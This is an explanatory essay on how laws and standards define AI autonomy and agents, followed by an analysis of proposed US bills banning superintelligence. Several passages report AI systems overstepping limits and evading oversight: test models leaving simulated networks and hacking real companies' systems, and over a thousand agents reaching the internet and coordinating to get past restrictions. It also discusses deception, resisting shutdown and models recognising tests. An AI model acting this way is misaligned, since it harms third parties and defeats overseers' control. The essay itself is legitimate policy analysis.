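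Microsoft's draft code is useful because it treats capability, autonomy and obedience to human control as separate properties that can conflict. But writing the code does not make models follow it. Microsoft had not yet used it in training when it published the draft, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. To find out whether the training had worked, Microsoft would have to measure how often its models break the rules when they have both the skill and the opportunity. That measurement is unreliable when models can tell they are being tested.

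## How do laws and standards define autonomy, and do they cover AI agents?

Laws and standards define autonomy differently. Under some, a system is autonomous if it works with a little independence from people, and under others only if it can change its own goals. The EU AI Act covers most AI agents because its definition of an AI system requires little autonomy. But the Act's stricter duties depend mainly on an agent's purpose, so an agent's freedom to act doesn't trigger them by itself.

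### Five texts and one hiring agent

Suppose an employer sets up an agent that reads job applications and emails rejections to unsuitable candidates. The employer chose the criteria, and nobody checks the results.

| Text | Test | Does the hiring agent meet it? | What the test is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) and recital 12 | Some independence from human involvement | Yes | Part of the definition of an AI system |
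| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to change its own domain of use or goals | No | Shared vocabulary |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A position on a range from fully manual to fully autonomous | Yes, near the autonomous end | Voluntary guidance |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with serious effects on a person | Yes | A right for the person affected |
| US defence act of 2018 | Work in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight" | Probably | One of several ways to count as AI |

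ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary, sets the strictest test, calling a system autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goals "without external intervention, control or oversight". The standard classes systems that fail this test by their degree of automation, up to full automation, in which a system performs its whole mission alone. The hiring agent is fully automated on this scale but not autonomous, because it cannot switch itself from recruitment to another domain, such as trading shares, or change its own goals.

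*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, uses "full autonomy" to mean what the ISO standard calls full automation, and dismisses the higher level as "the domain of science fiction". That is too quick, because a system could reach the higher level by changing its domain of use while keeping its goal. Claude Mythos 5 did something close to this when it strayed outside the simulated network in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a similar case, which Google disclosed in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model found information online, guessed credentials and got into the systems of three real companies. Neither model adopted a new purpose, and both arguably left their domain by mistake rather than modifying it. A legislator who borrowed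 the ISO wording would have to decide whether that difference matters.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "autonomy" more loosely. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes arrangements between people and AI that range "from fully autonomous to fully manual". A system may decide alone, leave the decision to an expert or offer a second opinion. In this sense, autonomy is a property of the arrangement rather than the program. NIST also refers to "varying levels of autonomy", the phrase used in the AI Act. The overlap is unsurprising because Sun and colleagues traced most official definitions of an AI system back to the OECD.

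The US defence act counts a system as AI if it works in unpredictable circumstances without significant oversight, or if it can learn from experience and improve with data. A spam filter that an employee watches all day could therefore qualify through learning alone. The definition, written years before companies sold agents of the present kind, also covers systems designed to act rationally and gives an "intelligent software agent" as an example. Since learning or a likeness to human thinking is enough to qualify, an official can't infer how closely anyone supervises a system from its status as AI under this law.

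### Decisions without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a narrower test. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

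Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a debt, and a lender refused an applicant with a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though, on a literal reading, SCHUFA had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision.

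After this ruling, how much people rely on a program's output matters, not only whether a person is involved. If a manager approved the hiring agent's rejections without reading them, the employer would have a weak case that Article 22 did not apply. Reviewers who do this are probably common. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn of a clear risk that people stop exercising their own judgement and rubber-stamp what an AI suggests.

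In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, had already changed the rule through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and allows most such decisions, with safeguards, unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records.

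Article 22 concerns the autonomy of a decision rather than of a system. An agent could book travel and reorder stationery unsupervised for years without triggering it. This limit is sensible for a law about fairness to individuals, but it means Article 22 cannot serve as a general rule for agents.

### How car engineers divide the task

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, avoids much of this confusion in J3016, its standard for driving automation. The standard divides driving into parts and assigns each to the person or the system.

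| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Shared: the system does one, the person the other | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Set conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Set conditions |
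| 4 | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

The last column is as important as the others because a level applies only in the conditions for which the manufacturer says it designed the system, such as motorways in dry weather. A car can be at Level 3 on a motorway and have no automation at all on a mountain track.

These levels establish who should have been paying attention at a given moment, which a court needs to know after a crash. They do not rank skill. A shuttle that drives slowly around a closed car park with nobody responsible for taking over is at Level 4, while a car that handles heavy motorway traffic but needs a driver on standby is at Level 3, though its task is much harder. SAE also advises against calling these vehicles "autonomous" because even the most advanced ones do not govern themselves. Using "autonomous"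 to mean self-governing is close to the ISO sense of the word.

The method works because driving is one activity with familiar parts. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what Reed and colleagues call, in effect, a driving test for vehicles. An agent that can write code, answer customers and pay bills would need a separate list of parts and conditions for each job. Its developer could write these lists for the most common jobs, but not for every task a customer might think of.

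### Eleven definitions of agentic AI

Most official descriptions of agents are much less exact. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven of them with technical documents from six companies that develop agents: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They also used the documents to write their own definition.

The survey calls its eleven texts "regulatory instruments and industry frameworks", but only one, the EU AI Act, is binding law. The others include government guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales, an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The survey is therefore better evidence of how officials and companies talk about agents than of what the law requires.

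Osmond and Jego start from how an agent works:

1. The model produces some text.
2. An ordinary program around the model reads the text as an instruction to use a tool, for example to query a database.
3. The program carries out the instruction.
4. It adds the result to the text the model will see next.
5. The cycle repeats until the program reaches a stopping condition.

Without the loop and the tools, even the most advanced model only returns text. The two researchers conclude that agency comes from loops, tools and permissions, not from how advanced a model is. They criticise the G7 for directing its guidance at "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", since an older, smaller model with write access to a database can be more of an agent than the best chatbot. This is a good argument about what makes something an agent, but capability still matters because a better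 model can do more with the same tools.

They find four recurring errors, the clearest of which is defining agentic AI by the number of agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. A European Commission report on the agent industry does the same. A law with that definition would miss a single agent with access to a company's bank account, and it could cover a group of models that can only exchange messages with each other.

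Another error is to describe software in terms of human thought. The New South Wales guidance describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act". Osmond and Jego fear that this language leads regulators to supervise a machine's supposed judgement instead of checking its access rights. Their advice about access rights is sound, but their own definition uses much the same vocabulary, describing a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

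They also overstate how tightly developers control an agent. They write that its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and its tools strictly limit what it does. An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, but its prompt is only text, which the model may not follow. Even strictly enforced permissions allow a wide range of actions, because an agent that can send email can send any email. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, worries that companies will give agents purposes that are too broad. Osmond and Jego reply that the fault would lie with the developer's access controls, but a company can set those controls correctly and still give the agent a badly chosen goal.

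Osmond and Jego's third complaint is about learning and memory. In its press release, the Bank of Singapore promises an agent that improves through "memory and learning". In most agents, the model's parameters stay fixed after release. The apparent memory is stored text that the surrounding program retrieves and adds to the model's input. Osmond and Jego infer that "the system has not changed at all", so a rule that required a new assessment whenever an agent "learned" would waste effort.

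That is true of the model but not of the whole system. An agent may stop checking a supplier's invoices if its notes come to include a remark that they are always correct. Nannini and colleagues call such changes "runtime behavioral drift" and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift. Their position is more useful to a regulator, who needs to know whether an agent now treats people differently, whichever part of the software caused the change.

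### Does autonomy have levels?

The fourth error in the survey is the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. Osmond and Jego argue that "varying levels of autonomy", the phrase in the AI Act and NIST's framework, puts chatbots and agents on one scale and implies that they differ only in how much a person is involved. In their view the difference is structural, because an agent has a loop and tools and a chatbot does not. Nannini and colleagues read the phrase in the Act as covering a range from agents that need a person to confirm every action to agents that need no confirmation.

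The second reading is possible. Suppose an agent pays 100 invoices a month, eight of them for more than €5,000. Its owner could approve every payment, only the eight large ones, or none. The agent would then make 0, 92 or 100 payments without approval, using the same loop, tools and model in each case. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the action. A developer can require that step for some actions and not for others, so their own definition allows for degrees.

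They are right that removing people does not turn a chatbot into an agent. A chatbot whose answers nobody reads still cannot pay an invoice. A system's tools, which are an affordance, determine which actions it can take, while its autonomy depends on how often it must ask before acting. The Act's phrase "varying levels" conflates the two. This is harmless in a definition with no minimum level, but it would be a serious fault in a rule that imposed duties above a certain level.

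Osmond and Jego also warn that defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" would exempt simpler agents at Level 3 that already have tools and a loop. None of the eleven definitions they quote uses such numbers, so the warning applies to a hypothetical rule. They also call levels of autonomy a fallacy, so it is odd that they use a numbered scale to describe the danger.

Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the user gives to the agent. The employer decided that the hiring agent should recruit, but the agent works out for itself how to read and compare applications. The ISO standard requires something like goal autonomy, while most of the other texts require only solution autonomy. Much of the disagreement about whether today's agents are "truly" autonomous comes from this difference. Solution autonomy is often enough to raise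 safety concerns, because an agent can do serious damage by pursuing a harmless goal in a way its user never expected.

### Agents are covered but not automatically high-risk

The AI Act does not use "agent" as a legal category. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry in its official Q&A, that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover agents. The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported the update in May.

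An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the EU AI Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can both apply. The model's provider has duties for the model, and the agent's provider has duties for the system. According to the European Commission, the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and developers may need to build in safeguards against such conduct. An agent that interacts with people or generates content must also meet the Act's transparency rules.

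The high-risk rules apply only if the agent has a listed purpose or a safety role in a regulated product. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine types and argue that an agent's legal position depends much more on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect than on how the developer built it. Four of their types show how much the legal position can differ.

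| Agent | What it can do | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Rank candidates, hold first interviews by chat, draft rejections | High-risk rules |
| Customer service | Look up orders, issue refunds | Transparency; high-risk rules if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding | Write, run and deploy software | Transparency |
| Accounting | Check invoices, trigger payments | High-risk rules if it assesses creditworthiness |

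The coding agent may have the widest powers of the four, since running code lets it do almost anything its computer allows, yet it is subject to some of the lightest duties. This ranking makes sense if the harm is unfair treatment of job applicants, but much less sense if the harm is an agent breaking into other companies' systems, as happened in several tests in 2026. For that danger, the Act relies on its rules for the underlying model, and only if the model has systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice then calls for the provider to test the model with tools and in realistic agent set-ups. The Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be "decisive" when it considers whether to designate the model as a systemic risk.

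A person's involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's draft guidelines take this view because supervision cannot change the purpose or field of a system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The GDPR works the other way. If a manager read every application and made up her own mind, Article 22 would no longer apply to the hiring agent's recommendations, but the agent would still be high-risk under the AI Act. Both rules are reasonable. Article 22 protects people from decisions that no human has considered, while the high-risk rules also address biased advice that a human might follow. (The AI Act does exempt some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people.)

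### What is a do-anything agent for?

The high-risk rules assume that a provider can state what its system is for. But many agents will attempt any office task, and customers choose the tasks later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system is then classified as high-risk. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the product sorting job applications.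 The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026.

Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", because it had been unsettled whether authorities could look past a provider's own description. The draft does remove the easiest way to avoid the high-risk category. But if two companies sold the same agent, one as an assistant for anything and the other with a clear and consistent exclusion of recruitment, education and the other listed fields, only the first would be selling a high-risk system. Most providers of general agents will presumably write such exclusions, and the practical question will then be whether they enforce them.

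A customer who ignores the exclusion and uses the second agent for recruitment may take on the provider's duties, because under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. This rule works when a person makes the change, but it is harder to apply when the agent chooses the steps. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear her inbox, which contains forty job applications. The agent compares them, rejects thirty-five applicants and books interviews with the other five. The agent's provider had excluded recruitment and the manager never asked for it, so it is hard to say who changed the intended purpose.

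Osmond and Jego go further and argue that the concept does not work for agents, since a developer can know the goal but cannot foresee each action. That overstates the difficulty, because the Act requires only a description of the use and its context. An employer can likewise say what a human assistant is for without predicting each letter the assistant will write. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the provider make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This method suits an agent with six well-defined tools, but it helps less with an agent that has a web browser or can run its own code, because either tool allows a practically unlimited range of actions.

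### Who is responsible for the agent?

The AI Act gives different duties to a system's provider, who develops it or has it developed, and its deployer, who uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that this division no longer holds for agents. Their example is a company that downloads a free model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They call the company a deployer and say the Act has no clear framework for its responsibility.

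The Act has separate roles for the provider of a model and the provider of a system, so it handles this case better than they suggest when they describe the provider as the creator of the underlying model. A company that builds an agent around someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that agent, even if it is also the only user. Nannini and colleagues also treat the model and the agent as "two distinct regulatory objects".

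The harder problem is that the company with the duty may not know enough to fulfil it. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know their own business but not the weaknesses. Suppliers may keep risks secret for commercial reasons or be unaware of them. Some risks appear only when one company's model is combined with another company's tools. If an insurer's agent wrongly cancels policies because it misreads a supplier's database, neither the model's developer nor the supplier could easily have found the fault alone.

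The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate when a customer turns its system into a high-risk one and becomes the provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must share technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

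The exception works poorly with the draft guidelines on intended purpose. A provider that carefully excludes high-risk uses keeps its agent out of the high-risk class, and the same exclusion can free it from having to help a customer who uses the agent for a high-risk purpose anyway. That is fair to a provider whose customer has ignored clear instructions, but it leaves the company that knows least about the agent to assess it alone. It also gives every provider of a general agent another reason to write the exclusion.

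### Requirements written for single answers

Some of the Act's requirements are difficult to apply even to an agent that is clearly high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer. A tester can compare an image classifier's labels with the right ones, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision.

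Their example of how agents fail comes from a much less sensitive job. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in its office, where it chose the stock, set prices and was supposed to make a profit. The agent found suppliers for speciality drinks, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better there. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A score for the accuracy of individual answers would have missed much of this, because the losses built up over many small decisions and depended on who was talking to the agent. (A shop agent like this would not normally be high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it anyway.)

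Technical standards should eventually turn such requirements into something companies can test. According to Nannini and colleagues, providers are to consider a system's level of autonomy under the draft risk management standard, and the draft cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* records that by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development. The European Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary" and has sought outside help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

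NIST has approached AI agents through permissions. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. An organisation can apply such rules without defining autonomy, because it only needs to know which agent is requesting access and what the agent's owner has allowed it to do.

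## What would the proposed bans on superintelligence prohibit?

The leading proposal for a US ban on superintelligence, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), would probably also outlaw AI models that companies already sell. "Superintelligence" usually means a theoretical AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. The bill also covers systems with any one of six lesser traits. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September.

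| Part of the bill | What sets it off | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition test for superintelligence | Human-level or better thinking in many fields | Permanent ban |
| Disempowerment test for superintelligence | Enough ability to take power from humanity | Permanent ban |
| Precursors | Any one of six traits | Ban |
| Pause | Advanced AI development | A halt until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets rules, then approval before release |

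People who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Most of the laws described so far, when triggered, require documents, tests or safeguards, so an over-broad definition does much more damage in a criminal ban than in one of those laws.

### Two tests for superintelligence

The cognition test combines capability with generality. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, applies it to any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The word "match" extends the test to human-level AI, which most people would call AGI. Later press reports describe a higher threshold. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, refers to a system that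 "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds".

Some supporters of a ban set the bar higher still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Suppose that evaluators compare three systems with people on 100 cognitive tasks and count 80 as a broad range:

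| System | Matches or exceeds people on a broad range | Exceeds people on a broad range | Exceeds people on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to people on all 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Better on 80, worse on 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better on all 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evaluators would also have to decide which people to compare the system with. An average American can't translate Finnish, so a mediocre translation program is better at it than that person but much worse than a professional translator. Burden and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed their test of generality for the EU.

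Whether a ban covers systems that match people or only those that exceed them may already matter. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does, a ban on systems that match people would cover a product already on sale.

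The cognition test also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the required level. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise avoid the ban by leaving out a tool or memory store that any customer could quickly add. But it makes a model's legal status depend on what other people know how to do. If a researcher published an easy way to improve an existing model, that model could become illegal even if nobody had changed it.

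The disempowerment test doesn't require breadth. It covers systems capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", so a system that was very good at hacking and persuasion but poor at everything else could meet it. The words "plan and execute" suggest that the system does the work itself, which brings in autonomy. Execution also depends on affordances, since a model on an isolated computer can do very little to carry out its plans. The summary refers only to capabilities and doesn't specify whether officials should judge a model with the access it has or with any access that someone might give it.

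Sanders and Casar give overthrowing or "undermining" the US government as examples of disempowerment. "Undermining" is a much lower threshold than the rest of the test. A system that could run an effective disinformation campaign might undermine a government, but that is far less than taking power from humanity.

A system counts as superintelligent if it meets either test. This is reasonable because one test addresses worries about machines that outperform people in general, and the other addresses worries about machines with the particular skills needed to seize control.

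### The six precursors

The bill would separately ban any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Schlangen (2026), a critic of the bill writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, the term means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Schlangen identifies two, and Roll Call describes three more. The sixth is probably an ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives as an example of the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

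| Precursor | Property | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Capability | The speed of research also depends on a company's chips and staff |
| Hacking into computers | Capability | Harm also requires access to a network, an affordance |
| Giving "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability | Uplift depends on what the user could do without the system |
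| Deceiving humans | Capability, as worded | The danger lies mostly in propensity |
| Modifying its own functions | Capability and affordance | It is also a form of autonomy if nobody approves the changes |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | Capability, as worded | The danger lies mostly in propensity |

The precursor about deception confuses a capability with a propensity. Almost any language model can deceive people, since it only has to write a false sentence that a reader believes. A model that helps a novelist with a con man's dialogue uses the same skill. Safety researchers worry more about a model's propensity to mislead its users or developers in pursuit of some aim. A ban on the capability would apply equally to honest and dishonest models, so training a model to tell the truth would not help a developer comply.

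The ability to resist shutdown raises a similar problem, but here the drafters have a better reason to start from capability. If a model cannot stop its operators from switching it off, they can correct its other faults. A model that could stop them might never do so, but its developer would have to rely on evidence about how it tends to behave, which is hard to collect when the model can tell that it is being tested.

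Self-modification could mean anything from taking notes to retraining. An agent that edits the instructions it will read next week changes its future behavior without changing its parameters. Retraining its own parameters is a much deeper change, and the agent can do it only if someone has given it access to them and enough computing power. A developer could therefore change whether the same model meets this precursor by changing its permissions. That would make this precursor easier to avoid than the others, provided officials judged the whole system and not what the model might do with different permissions.

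The precursor about weapons is the easiest to apply. Leading AI companies already test whether their models help with weapons, and the harm depends mainly on the ability itself. But "uplift" has no natural minimum. Even a chemistry textbook gives a beginner some uplift, so officials would need to say how much is too much.

### Why one precursor is enough

A list of alternatives is at least as broad as its broadest item. Suppose each of the six traits occurs in a fifth of AI models, independently of the others. Then about 74% of models (1 − 0.8^6) have at least one trait, and about one in 15,600 (0.2^6) has all six. Real traits cluster, since a model that is good at hacking is often good at AI research too, so the true gap would be smaller. But if even one item describes nearly every model, as deception may well do, the list covers nearly every model, however precise the other five items are.

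The phrase "could lead to" adds another difficulty. Reason treats any listed trait as sufficient, so a chatbot that could deceive people would be illegal even if nobody could turn it into a superintelligence. A developer might answer that the phrase limits the list, so a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence in that particular system. This reading would exempt the chatbot, but a court would have to predict how AI will develop before deciding whether a crime had taken place.

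The ban also covers more conduct than most AI laws. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, and deployment includes use inside a company. Covering internal use makes sense, since a model can escape, or sabotage its developer's work, before anyone sells it. A ban on possession goes much further, because it could apply to a student who has downloaded a free model with one of the prohibited traits.

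Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. The ban applies to systems that "display" a trait, and a developer is less likely to see a trait it never tests for. If only intentional violations were crimes, companies would therefore have a strong reason to stop testing. A penalty for recklessness weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, since a worrying test result would also be good evidence for a prosecutor.

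The bill may give developers a way to repair a model. Sanders and Casar say in their summary that the new department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" and the destruction of superintelligence. A developer could remove some knowledge of virology by leaving the relevant papers out of the training data. Hacking skill would be harder to remove without also removing the skill to find and fix security flaws, because the two are largely the same. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would change only its propensity to help with them, so it would not satisfy a rule about what the model can do.

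### The same traits joined by "and"

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would cover far fewer systems. It was introduced by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. To count as superintelligence under the bill, a system must operate autonomously for long periods, have human-level cognition across many fields, and be able to modify itself. Four imaginary systems illustrate the effect of requiring all three properties instead of any one.

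| System | Runs alone for long periods | Human-level in many fields | Modifies itself | Covered with "and" | Covered with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot with expert knowledge of most subjects | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Simple program that rewrites its own code | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert agent that works for months and retrains itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

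The Hawley-Blumenthal definition joins its elements with "and", so it describes one recognisable kind of machine, the last in the table. A system must pass separate tests for autonomy, capability and generality, so the definition does not confuse them. The same words joined by "or" would cover a thermostat. The Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493, is closer to the "or" version because self-modification, which is only one element of the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, would be enough for a ban.

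Requiring all three elements also creates a problem, because the definition would then exclude an expert agent that worked alone for months but could not modify itself, even though it might be extremely dangerous. A developer could also avoid being covered by disabling just one element.

That drawback is smaller in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill because it does not ban superintelligence. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. Training compute appears to determine which systems must take part, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025). If so, a model could fall outside the definition of superintelligence and still have to be evaluated.

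A third Senate bill, S. 2604, concerns AGI and would ban nothing. It was introduced on 31 July 2025, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025). According to BillTrack50, the bill would create a committee of senior defence officials to study progress towards AGI, assess what adversaries can do with it and write a strategy for the Pentagon to adopt it. A vague definition of AGI would do little harm in this bill, because a committee can study a system that turns out not to matter. If "match or exceed" is the test for superintelligence in S. 5493, Sanders and Casar would prohibit human-level AI that S. 2604 would have the Pentagon prepare to use.

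### Would today's models be illegal?

Schlangen's main argument in Reason is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed. In September, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

The companies have published better evidence than press releases, which a court would not treat as findings about any particular model. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 above its lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. Either statement would give a prosecutor a strong start, because the prosecutor would need to prove only one precursor.

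The evidence is less certain for the first precursor, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly".

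Schlangen adds that "automate" needs no such adverb, so a model that automated research without speeding it up would still qualify. That is right, but "automate" is also ambiguous. If it means automating the whole research process, a model would have to replace the researchers, which METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to do. If automating any part is enough, an ordinary coding assistant qualifies.

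Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke enthusiastically about possible "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reported. Many narrow medical programs would fall outside the ban. A general model that can plan experiments, write code and analyse results for medical researchers would be more likely to be banned, because AI researchers need the same skills.

The sponsors may want to prohibit today's leading models, since they argue that companies have already lost control of them. If so, the bill's name is misleading, and a public debate about future superintelligence would be a poor way to decide whether to withdraw products that people use now. If the sponsors don't want to prohibit these models, they need to set a minimum level for each precursor.

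### The case for acting early

Sanders and Casar base their case on recent failures to control AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get past their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The office also argues that the companies have not kept their promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind.

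These incidents are good evidence that voluntary controls have failed, but weaker evidence for a ban based on capability, because the agents did not need to be superintelligent to cause them. The agents tried to get past restrictions, which is a matter of propensity, and gained internet access, which is an affordance. Rules on isolating and monitoring models would have addressed both problems more directly than a capability ban.

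The argument about timing is stronger. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Resistbot's online petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* repeats this argument in asking Congress to pass the bill. Governments apply the same principle to nuclear weapons when they restrict highly enriched uranium before anyone has assembled a bomb.

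That comparison supports having precursors, but the ones in this bill lack the agreed measure and permitted level that uranium enrichment has. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and most power stations use uranium far below weapons grade. There is no agreed scale for deception or self-modification, and the bill's list, as Reason and Roll Call describe it, doesn't set a level below which a precursor is allowed.

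Some employees of AI companies support a ban despite these difficulties. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone who believes that would accept a ban much broader than necessary, because losing some useful products matters far less than human extinction.

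The treaty proposal makes a similar argument for less pessimistic readers. It recommends postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. But its definition of superintelligence requires a system to be better than people at every cognitive task. The argument gives less support to banning a human-level chatbot, unless such a system would quickly lead to superintelligence. Much of the disagreement over the precursors is therefore about how soon superintelligence would follow them.

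Opponents focus more on what a ban would prevent. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs (ITIF, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, takes superintelligence more seriously. He praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act, but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

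A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence worldwide. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Campaigners are seeking similar bans abroad, including in Britain, where the group ControlAI is active, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

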